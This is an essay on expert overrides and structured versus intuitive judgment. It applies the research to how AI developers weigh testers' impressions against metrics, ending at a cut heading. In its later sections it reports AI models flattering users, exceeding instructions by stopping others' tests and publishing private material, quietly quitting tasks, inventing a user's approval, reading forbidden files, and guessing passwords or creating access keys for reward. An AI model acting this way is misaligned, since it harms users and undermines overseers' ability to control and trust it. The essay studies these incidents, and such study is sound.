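A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave hotline staff a risk score for each family reported to them, but a fault made it miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. The staff had other information about the families, including what the caller had said, so they could sometimes tell that a score didn't fit.

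Experts can also deceive themselves when they rely on private information, so they should give a reason for an override that is specific enough for someone else to check. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, want probation officers to keep some discretion, partly because officers can notice things that are hard to enter into a formula, such as a person's demeanor in an interview. But they also warn that people in the justice system tend to concentrate on facts that don't predict reoffending.

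Experience with the Static-99, a risk score for sexual offenders, suggests that experts' overrides are more accurate when they have better reasons for them. When supervising officers changed the score at their own discretion, they agreed poorly on when to do so and made it slightly less accurate. Accuracy improved when they based the changes on risk factors from another established scale.

By this standard, a tester who says that an AI model "felt" slightly off has not yet given a good reason for an override. Some testers said this about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company released anyway. A tester who reports that the model praises bad plans whenever the user sounds upset has given a much better reason, because a colleague can check whether it happens again.

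Even a specific reason can be wrong, so an institution also needs a record of how earlier overrides turned out. Before the outcome is known, the expert should write down the rule's recommendation, the override and the reason for it. Grove and Meehl thought a supervised clerk could track the results.

A short run of correct overrides may be luck, and it is hard to get enough cases to tell. The bail judges averaged about 110 overrides each, yet Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show reliably which ones outperformed the algorithm.

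Institutions can learn faster by also grouping overrides by the reason given. If many judges override the rule to release defendants who have just entered drug treatment, the court can soon see whether those overrides tend to be right. If they do, the court can add drug treatment to the rule, and judges will no longer need to override it for that reason.

Some overrides are hard to score because they prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. A judge who detains a defendant never sees how the defendant would have behaved if released, and a developer who withholds a model never sees how it would have behaved in public use. The bail researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because dozens of judges had handled thousands of similar cases. A developer with a few releases a year has no comparable data, so it can count the times its testers wrongly approved a model much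 more easily than the times they wrongly objected to one.

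## Do expert impressions help when they are one input among several?

An expert's impression can improve a prediction if the expert records it separately and it is weighted by a fixed procedure. It helps less, and sometimes does harm, when the expert mentally combines it with the other evidence. The studies of overrides tested experts who made the final prediction, but experts can also supply information for another person or a formula to combine.

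### Sawyer's comparison

Meehl compared ways of combining information. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer argued that the way people collect it matters too. Tests and personnel records are mechanical ways of collecting information, while interviews are clinical. An expert or a formula can then combine either kind of information, or both, which makes six methods.

*A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) reproduces a summary of 45 studies that Sawyer sorted this way. The last three columns show how often each method predicted significantly better than its competitor, about as well, or significantly worse.

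| Source of the information | Combined by | Comparisons | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Expert | Formula | 12 | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| Tests and records | Expert | 12 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Tests and records | Formula | 32 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | Expert | 24 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | Formula | 10 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The best method was to collect expert impressions as well as tests and records, and combine them all by formula. Experts who had both kinds of information never outperformed another method, and they were outperformed more often than experts who had only tests and records. Even experts who also saw a formula's prediction did worse than a formula that used all the information.

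But there are only ten comparisons, and the methods were compared with different alternatives, so we can't tell from the table how much the experts' information added to the tests. The psychologist Robert Holt also objected that some of the formulas had never been tested on new cases and that some of the "clinicians" hardly qualified as clinicians. Pederson tried four of the methods on the same managers in a Canadian government department and found no general difference between the methods. That was a weak test, because only three of the validities differed reliably from zero in new cases.

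Pederson also describes studies of *assessment centers*, where trained observers watch managers in interviews and work exercises. Some of these studies directly measured what the observers added. In a 1958 study, two ability tests had a combined validity of .27, and adding clinical procedures and exercises raised it to .30 and .33. In a 1969 study, a formula that used tests, exercises and ratings of personal characteristics reached a validity of .62, compared with .37 for the assessors' overall judgment. The researchers tested that formula on the same managers they had used to build it, which can inflate its validity. A 1971 study of more than 5,900 people at the Bell telephone companies had much less room for such inflation, and its formula reached .46, compared with .44 for the assessors' judgment.

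### How much a second input can add

Suppose a test has validity r₁, an expert's impression has validity r₂, and the two correlate s with each other. With the best possible weights, their combined validity R is given by

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂s) / (1 − s²)

The table applies this to a test with a validity of .40. The last column shows the result of putting the test and the impression on the same scale and adding them.

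| Validity of the impression | Correlation with the test | Combined validity, best weights | Combined validity, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .20 | .46 | .45 |
| .30 | .75 | .40 | .37 |
| 0 | 0 | .40 | .28 |

In the first row, the impression contains information the test missed, and even crude weights capture most of the benefit. In the second row, the impression is just as accurate but adds nothing to what the test already measured, so giving it equal weight makes the prediction worse. In the third row, the impression is noise, and giving it equal weight loses almost a third of the test's validity.

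Even if an expert's impressions are better than chance, an institution needs to know how far they overlap with the evidence it already has. It can learn this only by recording the impressions, the other evidence and the outcomes.

### Experts as observers

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease is the classic case of experts who rated individual features usefully but combined them poorly. A formula could predict survival time from the pathologists' ratings of those features, but their overall ratings could not. According to Dawes, all 193 patients died, and some of the overall ratings correlated with survival time in the wrong direction.

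The comparison is a little unfair to the pathologists. They were rating the severity of the disease, which isn't quite the same as forecasting survival, and the regression was fitted to the survival times. Still, an overall severity rating unrelated to survival is of little use to anyone who wants a prognosis.

Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger used this distinction to defend clinicians in *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004). They accepted Meehl's evidence about combining information but thought psychologists had wrongly taken it as evidence against clinical observation. In their view, a clinician who has spent months with a patient knows a great deal that no questionnaire captures, and needs a better way to report it.

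Their main example was the Shedler-Westen Assessment Procedure, a set of 200 statements about personality. Some describe behavior, and others require inference, such as whether the patient tends to blame other people for failures. The clinician sorts the statements into eight piles, from irrelevant to highly descriptive, with a fixed number in each pile. The fixed numbers prevent one clinician from calling every patient extreme while another calls everyone average. A formula then combines the results.

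This meets Meehl's requirements, since he always allowed ratings by skilled clinicians as inputs. The evidence that such descriptions predict later events is less secure. In many of the studies, the same clinician described the patient's personality and reported the patient's history, such as arrests or hospital stays. Knowing that a patient has been arrested three times probably changes which statements the clinician chooses, and this may explain some of the correlation.

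### Gut feelings and worry

Westen's clinicians could say what they had noticed, but a doctor may examine a feverish child, find nothing alarming and still feel, without knowing why, that something is wrong. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, tested whether this feeling helps identify serious infections.

General practitioners and community pediatricians in Flanders saw 3,890 children with acute illnesses. At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, they recorded whether their clinical impression was of a serious illness and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. A panel that had not seen these answers later decided which children had been hospitalized with a serious infection.

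The doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. They were wrong about six. The table shows how often the doctors had a gut feeling about these 3,369 children.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The *likelihood ratio* of a warning sign is the share of ill people who have it divided by the share of well people who have it. Here it is 33% divided by 1.3%, or 25.5. A gut feeling therefore raised the estimated chance of a serious infection from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. Serious infections were so rare that the doctors still had 22 false alarms for every case they caught.

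The estimate also depends on the doctors feeling uneasy about just two of the six children. If it had been one child, the ratio would have been about 13, and if it had been three, about 38. The published margin of error runs from 7.9 to 82.

A 1-in-23 chance of serious infection is high enough to justify another look, though not to treat every such child. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor with this feeling examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the parents what to watch for. Doctors seem to need this advice, because of the 21 children in the whole study who were admitted to hospital with a serious infection, nine were not referred at the first visit, and the doctor had felt that something was wrong in four of those nine.

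The strongest influences on the feeling included a history of convulsions and the parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. Drowsiness, unusual breathing and weight loss also contributed. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in whether doctors had the feeling. More experienced doctors had it less often, possibly because they had learned to include the same signs in their ordinary assessment, but their feelings were no more accurate.

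Parents' worry seems informative in its own right. In a 2010 review in *The Lancet*, Van den Bruel and colleagues reported a likelihood ratio of 14.4 for parental concern, though the figure came from a single study in general practice.

Later results are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 English children with coughs and respiratory infections. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that a clinician's gut feeling was unrelated to whether the child came back sicker. The feeling may have reflected symptoms the doctors had already recorded, as in the second row of the earlier table. But doctors who had the feeling also prescribed more antibiotics and sent more children to hospital, which could have prevented some bad outcomes. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional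 and child and family factors influencing the timing of admission to hospital* found only one study besides the Flemish one. In that study, gut feelings were more common about children who had a serious bacterial infection, but they did not predict it to a statistically significant degree.

Research on nurses has gone further in measuring what worry adds to a formal score. Hospitals often calculate an early warning score from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. In a 2016 study of 3,522 surgical patients, Gooske Douw and colleagues asked nurses in a Dutch hospital whether they were worried about each patient and which of nine signs they had noticed. The signs included agitation, a change in breathing and an unexplained sense that something was wrong. About 3% of the patients later died unexpectedly or needed unplanned intensive or high-dependency care.

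The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a method would rank a patient who deteriorated above one who did not, so guessing would score 50%. The vital signs scored 86% and the nurses' worry alone scored 81%. Adding a yes or no about worry to the vital signs raised the score only to 87%, but adding the nine signs behind the nurses' worry raised it to 91%. Some of this accuracy may be circular, since a worried nurse can call for help and so make a transfer to intensive care more likely.

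### The unstructured interview

In an *unstructured interview*, each interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a *structured interview*, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that structured interviews predict job performance with a validity of .42, compared with .19 for unstructured ones.

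*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) found that interviews can do harm, so a validity of .19 does not by itself show that an interview is worth having. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also received the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor. Most made a second prediction, about a student they had not met.

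Predictions made after an interview correlated .31 with actual grades, compared with .61 for predictions made without one. Earlier grades alone correlated .65, so the interviewers would have done best by using the earlier grades they were given as their predictions. Dana and colleagues call this effect *dilution*, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good evidence.

In one group, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break halfway through, the student began to answer by a secret rule instead of truthfully. The student said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. These interviewers were no less accurate than the others, and they were just as likely to say that they had learned a lot about the student (an average of 2.85 on a four-point scale, compared with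 2.72 after truthful answers to the same kind of question).

People can make a coherent story out of almost any answers, especially when they choose the next question. Dana and colleagues describe a job applicant who had been told the wrong time and arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was five minutes early. She was hired on the spot, and one of the interviewers later praised her for staying composed despite being late. The panel had asked nothing that tested this impression. A person who chats freely with an AI model to judge its character is also conducting an unstructured interview, and can keep asking questions until the answers fit a story.

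The harm did not appear in a second experiment, where 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions correlated .28 with actual grades after an interview and .26 without one. Earlier grades were a weaker guide in this experiment (.37), so there was less good evidence for the interviews to dilute. The two experiments involved only seven and eight sets of grades, so the results could easily change with different students. The evidence that interviews failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hurt.

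The misplaced confidence appeared in both experiments. After viewers in the second experiment learned that half the interviews were random, 19 of the 32 who had seen a random one still judged it genuine. In a third experiment, 169 students read about the different kinds of interview and ranked them by how much they would help. Most (57%) preferred a random interview to no interview.

In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston accept 50 more students late in the year. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their first postgraduate year, they had done about as well as the students the school had chosen first.

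### Separate ratings first, an overall impression afterward

Structure can improve an interviewer's overall impression as well as the interview itself. In the mid-1950s the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, then a lieutenant, to improve the interviews it used to assign recruits to combat units. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers talked to each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and formed a general impression, which turned out to be nearly useless. Kahneman, who had read Meehl's book, chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before starting on the next.

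The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to complete the six ratings as instructed, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score from 1 to 5.

Several months later, Kahneman compared the scores with commanding officers' evaluations of several hundred soldiers. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. The army adopted a formula that gave the two equal weight.

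Kahneman was writing half a century later and gives no correlations. It is also unclear how much the closed-eyes score added, since the interviewers had just rated the six traits and may have been averaging them in their heads. If the closed-eyes score and the combined trait score each had a validity of .30 and correlated .60 with each other, adding them would have raised the validity only to about .34. The story does suggest that the same kind of intuition that failed when it came first became useful after the interviewers had gathered relevant facts.

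Psychologists who assess violent offenders and psychiatric patients use a similar sequence, called *structured professional judgment*. A common instrument, the HCR-20, lists ten risk factors about the person's history, five about current mental state and five about future circumstances. The assessor rates each factor and then calls the person's risk low, moderate or high. No formula connects the ratings to the conclusion, so an assessor may decide that a single factor, such as a plan to kill a particular person, is enough to call the risk high.

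Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart tested this in 2003 with 100 psychiatric patients whom courts had found not guilty because of a mental disorder. The assessors' final judgments predicted violence after release, and adding them to the total of the 20 ratings improved the prediction. We would expect this if assessors notice how the factors fit together, but two of the three researchers had helped write the HCR-20. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon's 2009 review of research on sexual offenders found that structured professional judgment was more accurate than unstructured judgment but less accurate than actuarial scales. Structure seems to remove some of the weaknesses of clinical judgment without usually making it better than a good formula.

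Kahneman later adapted the army method for company boards. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), he, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony call it the Mediating Assessments Protocol. A board that is considering an acquisition would proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the deal in detail, it lists the separate questions that matter, such as the quality of the other company's technology and the strength of its managers.
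2. Different people gather the facts on each question and rate it independently, preferably by comparison with similar companies.
3. The board discusses the ratings one at a time and puts off any talk of the final decision.
4. Only after seeing all the ratings together do the members use their intuition to decide.

The delay keeps an early favorable impression from coloring every later rating. It also lets a board see where its members disagree, such as when everyone admires the technology but half doubt the managers. Support for the protocol comes mainly from research on structured interviews, because a company makes too few acquisitions to test it easily. Unlike the army's method, which gave the final impression exactly half the weight, the protocol allows the final impression to outweigh all the ratings.

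### People and AI together

Most of the recent research on combining judgment with a mechanical prediction has studied people who receive advice from an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

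The results below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the combination did better than the method named.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With people or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice made people more accurate on average, but an institution would have done better by using either the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. This is a demanding comparison, because the researchers could tell which was better only after seeing the results, and a lucky score by either would make the standard harder to meet.

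In one set of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with advice from an AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. When a similar group identified birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with advice from an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews were hardly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

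People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Showing them an explanation of the AI's advice, or how confident the AI was, made no clear difference, but the type of task did matter. Combinations did worse than the better method when people chose among fixed options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better on average (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

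The AI systems in these experiments are several generations old. Since giving people the final say lowered accuracy mainly where the AI was better, stronger systems should make such losses more common. In a 2024 trial that already fits this pattern, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose, with or without access to GPT-4. The physicians with access had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

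Fixed roles have worked better in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial that Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, about 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The rate of false alarms was nearly the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it shows only that the combination was better than radiologists without AI.

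A 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues tested the closest modern equivalent of Sawyer's best method. They took physicians' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases, collected diagnoses of the same cases from several language models, and combined the two sets by a fixed rule. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups made up only of physicians or only of models, because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. The physicians had answered without seeing the models' diagnoses, so nobody had to decide case by case whether to believe a model.

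## How have AI developers weighed testers' impressions against metrics?

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the metrics looked good, although some testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days and promised that such doubts could block future launches. Anthropic published its employees' impressions of a new model in April 2026 but asked readers not to weigh them against its formal tests. Researchers have still used what people notice about Anthropic's models, often to decide what to measure.

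### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One altered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers. OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

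Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills and traits such as math, coding and personality, held vibe checks, and A/B tested the model with a small number of users. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Employees had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

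The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as it later put it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

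OpenAI soon called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

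Under this policy, testers' impressions can block a model with good metrics, but OpenAI did not propose letting them override bad ones. It also did not say how many testers must object, or on what grounds, so the decision still depends on clinical judgment. The flattery tests are a more mechanical remedy, because a flattering model can fail them even if no tester feels uneasy.

### How much credit do the testers deserve?

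On the day OpenAI published its account, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the company's biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI's account only partly supports this.

No tester explicitly flagged flattery. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, which may have been the same problem described differently or a separate one. If OpenAI had held the model back because of these comments, its engineers still might not have known what to fix.

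OpenAI hadn't measured flattery, so the episode can't show that testers do better than a well-chosen metric. An automated test of how often the model praises bad plans might have caught the problem without testers.

Thumbs-up clicks are impressions too, so OpenAI was partly choosing between the considered views of a few experts and the quick reactions of many users. The user trial was also a poor check on this fault, because OpenAI counts thumbs-up clicks among its A/B measures and had just trained the model partly to earn them. A model trained to please people who click will tend to do well in a test that counts clicks, whether or not its answers are good for them.

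OpenAI also described only one launch, which it examined because it had gone badly. Its account doesn't show how often testers felt uneasy before launches that went well, which one would need to know to judge whether their unease is a useful warning. Suppose a company releases 20 models, two of them turn out badly, and testers were uneasy about both. If they were uneasy about no others, their unease correctly predicted a bad launch every time. If they were also uneasy about eight of the good models, it did so only two times in ten, and a company that always acted on it would have held back eight good models to stop two bad ones.

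False alarms may well be common. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) writes that developers often produce models that seem weird, and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about them. People may end up trying to convince themselves that a model is good or bad. He says many programmers still considered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worse than an earlier model because of its odd behavior, although its faults were minor compared with those of the GPT-4o update.

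Lambert nevertheless defends hands-on judgment. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and so many measurements make it easy to believe that nothing important is missing. Researchers also make their living by improving benchmark scores, so they tend to trust measurements over gut feelings. He thinks training a model on human preferences will always need "a qualitative eye".

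He quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. Bezos thinks this is because people usually collect the data correctly but measure the wrong thing, which describes the GPT-4o case well. But Bezos supports "usually" without counting the times when the anecdotes were wrong, and Meehl made the same complaint about clinicians.

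Lambert also observes that many people at AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model. Their experience may differ from an ordinary user's, which is a reason to doubt the testers. He wonders, too, whether the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, a tester who spent the whole session programming would have had little reason to object.

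### Anthropic's "Impressions" section

AI developers often accompany a new model with a system card, a long document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes, for the first time, a section called "Impressions". Anthropic explains that each model has an overall character that formal evaluations often fail to capture. People usually learn about this character by using the model and sharing its answers, but the public could not do so with Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

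Anthropic asks readers to treat these observations as "illustrative", not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. Employees contributed answers they found striking, revealing or amusing, so the answers are a poor guide to how often the model behaves that way. Anthropic adds that even confident claims in the section depend on a particular person and setting. For example, engineers who left the model to work alone for hours were impressed, while some who worked with it step by step found it slow and got less out of it, and both groups may have been right about their own use.

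Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview access to employees' online discussions about it, asked it to describe its own habits, and published the results. Separate copies consistently described a model that had firm opinions, wrote densely and assumed readers knew what it knew. Employees often called it the least flattering model they had worked with. But Anthropic warns that the model is prone to "overly crisp stories", and copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

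Other parts of the section are closer to formal metrics. Anthropic showed several models its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Anyone can repeat this count on the next model, but they can't repeat an employee's impression that the model is warm.

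Elsewhere in the same card, however, Anthropic lists "casual reports" from early users as primary behavioral evidence in its assessment of whether the model behaves as intended. The most common complaint about the final version was that it kept trying to finish a task when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic regards this as a milder form of the reckless behavior it had seen in earlier versions.

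Anthropic treats remarks about recklessness as evidence and remarks about personality as illustration, but the two kinds of remark are hard to separate. For example, some employees felt that Mythos Preview was "disrespectful" when it handed parts of a task to other AI agents. Anthropic reports this under "Impressions" but says the habit could have broader implications and that it would like to monitor it.

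### The psychiatrist's assessment

An outside psychiatrist judged the model's character more systematically, talking with an early version for about 20 hours in blocks of four to six hours. Within each block, the model could draw on everything said so far. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts, but did not assume that the model's inner workings resemble a person's.

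The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" and found that the model had good impulse control and a firm grasp of reality, but worried too much, monitored itself closely and was compulsively compliant. Its main concerns were loneliness, uncertainty about its identity and a need to earn its worth by performing well. The psychiatrist also found it "hyper-attuned" to the therapist's every word. This makes the rest of the assessment harder to interpret, because such an attentive model may supply whatever the interviewer's theory leads them to look for. The students who interviewed people giving random answers also felt they had learned a lot.

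The psychiatrist then turned part of this judgment into a formal metric based on 475 emotionally charged or neutral prompts, each sent as a single message. In 400 of them, the psychiatrist tried to provoke one of eight psychological defenses, such as denial or intellectualization (thinking excessively to avoid an uncomfortable feeling). The other 75 were controls that involved no conflict. Another Claude model scored the answers using a clinical rubric.

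| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers showing a defense | 15% | 11% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

The drop from 15% to 2% is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the last two models is less certain. If the percentages refer to the 400 prompts designed to provoke a defense, Opus 4.6 gave about 16 defensive answers and Mythos Preview about 8, a difference of roughly 1.7 standard errors that could easily be luck.

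Grove and Meehl wanted clinicians to use their hunches this way, by developing them into fixed procedures that others can repeat. The test allows comparisons between models, which 20 hours of conversation with one model could not. But it covers only a small part of what the psychiatrist concluded. For instance, the psychiatrist also predicted that the model would work well while suppressing distress about failure, and that this might make it less adaptable. Counting defensive replies to single messages can't test these predictions.

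The metric is a mechanical rule, and it also has not yet been validated against outcomes. Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for real-world behavior are hard to predict. It reports no evidence that models with fewer defensive answers treat people better, though a low score may be a good sign.

Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems have welfare, compared some of what Mythos Preview said about itself with what it did. Its researchers held 259 interviews with two unfinished versions of the model and also ran automated tests. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks its stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it liked creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. An interviewer who relied on its answers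 would have formed a clear but partly mistaken view of its preferences.

The interviews were more useful as a source of ideas. One version of the model said it would write "corporate positivity-speak" only reluctantly. Eleos then tested this and found that the model wrote it without protest when instructed to, but often declined when told that the user didn't care whether it got done. It did not treat other mundane tasks this way.

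### What drove Anthropic's decisions?

Before letting employees use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and ran about a dozen quick assessments. These included automated tests, a replay of real requests from employees, and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal secret keys. Anthropic found no evidence of a consistent harmful goal and made the model available internally on February 24, 2026.

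The most concerning behavior appeared only later, as employees used the model and Anthropic monitored it. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test running on a server, it stopped everyone's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version published an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

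The specialists' hands-on testing and the automated tests had missed the same problem. Anthropic explains that the worst behavior was rare and tended to occur in very long work sessions, which its automated tester struggled to imitate. Access was also restricted to a small group, so people tried the model on fewer kinds of tasks. Longer hands-on sessions might have helped, but a few testers can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work.

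Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release because of the model's skills, not anyone's sense of its character. In tests, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic says its formal policy for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy did not pick up this danger and reassuring that Anthropic held the model back anyway. He had earlier worried that cybersecurity wasn't one of the policy's main categories. Anthropic's decision resembles an override in a broken-leg case because it rested on a decisive fact that others could check.

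Anthropic did use employees' impressions to assess another risk, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. It asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than having no AI help, and their average answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Because the staff gave their impressions as numbers, Anthropic could compare them with a threshold, though people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

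Two months later Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, was for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models has no "Impressions" section and no section on a psychiatrist's assessment. Anthropic had introduced "Impressions" partly because the public couldn't try Mythos Preview, and that reason did not apply to Fable 5.

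The card summarizes informal reports from early testers, who complained that the model sometimes stopped complex work too soon, that its writing was hard to follow, and that in rare cases it hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this feedback did not match its measurements, but concluded that none of it meaningfully contradicted the picture from its formal evaluations. Where the two disagreed, Anthropic favored the metrics. It does not say in that passage which reports conflicted, so readers can't judge whether it was right to discount them.

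At least two of the complaints had support elsewhere in the card. Researchers examining the model's internal activity found that it sometimes stopped a task early, without telling the user, because of something like fatigue or a limit on how much text it could use. Automated monitoring also caught the model inventing a message in which a user approved a change to an experiment, then making the change. Early users had therefore noticed real problems, but these two examples don't show how often they were right.

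Anthropic also had an AI model check whether the published assessment reflected what employees were saying. Mythos Preview compared a draft with staff discussions and judged it fair. Anthropic thought the tone of this review was slightly too warm, given the possible concerns the model had listed alongside it. When Anthropic repeated the check in September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the reviewing model noted that the draft omitted some gaps that employees had identified in the tests. This check can bring employees' doubts into the published record, but only those the reviewing model mentions.

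Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again has no "Impressions" section. Its account of early use covers automated monitoring and one incident, but does not separately summarize casual reports. In that incident, an outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files it should not have been able to reach, once in thousands of trials. A further search showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic considered the incident minor, but it raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of other recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It acknowledges that outside evaluators had caught these cases and its own evaluations had not.

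The same card describes a problem that researchers found by reviewing training records by hand and then measured with a test. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. The model could earn rewards by guessing common passwords, or by more extreme steps such as creating new access keys. The researchers built the test from tasks that didn't have this fault in training. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess a password every time, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic then checked all its training tasks of this type and temporarily removed about half of them from future training.

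These researchers read records of what the model had done rather than forming an impression by talking with it. Still, a person had to recognize the behavior as a problem before anyone could count it. Anthropic had checked new tasks beforehand, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find the loopholes.

By November 2026 Anthropic was also citing testers' impressions to promote its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Early users had complained about dense writing in both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so they had at least identified a fault that Anthropic later considered worth fixing.

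### Could a model fool both?

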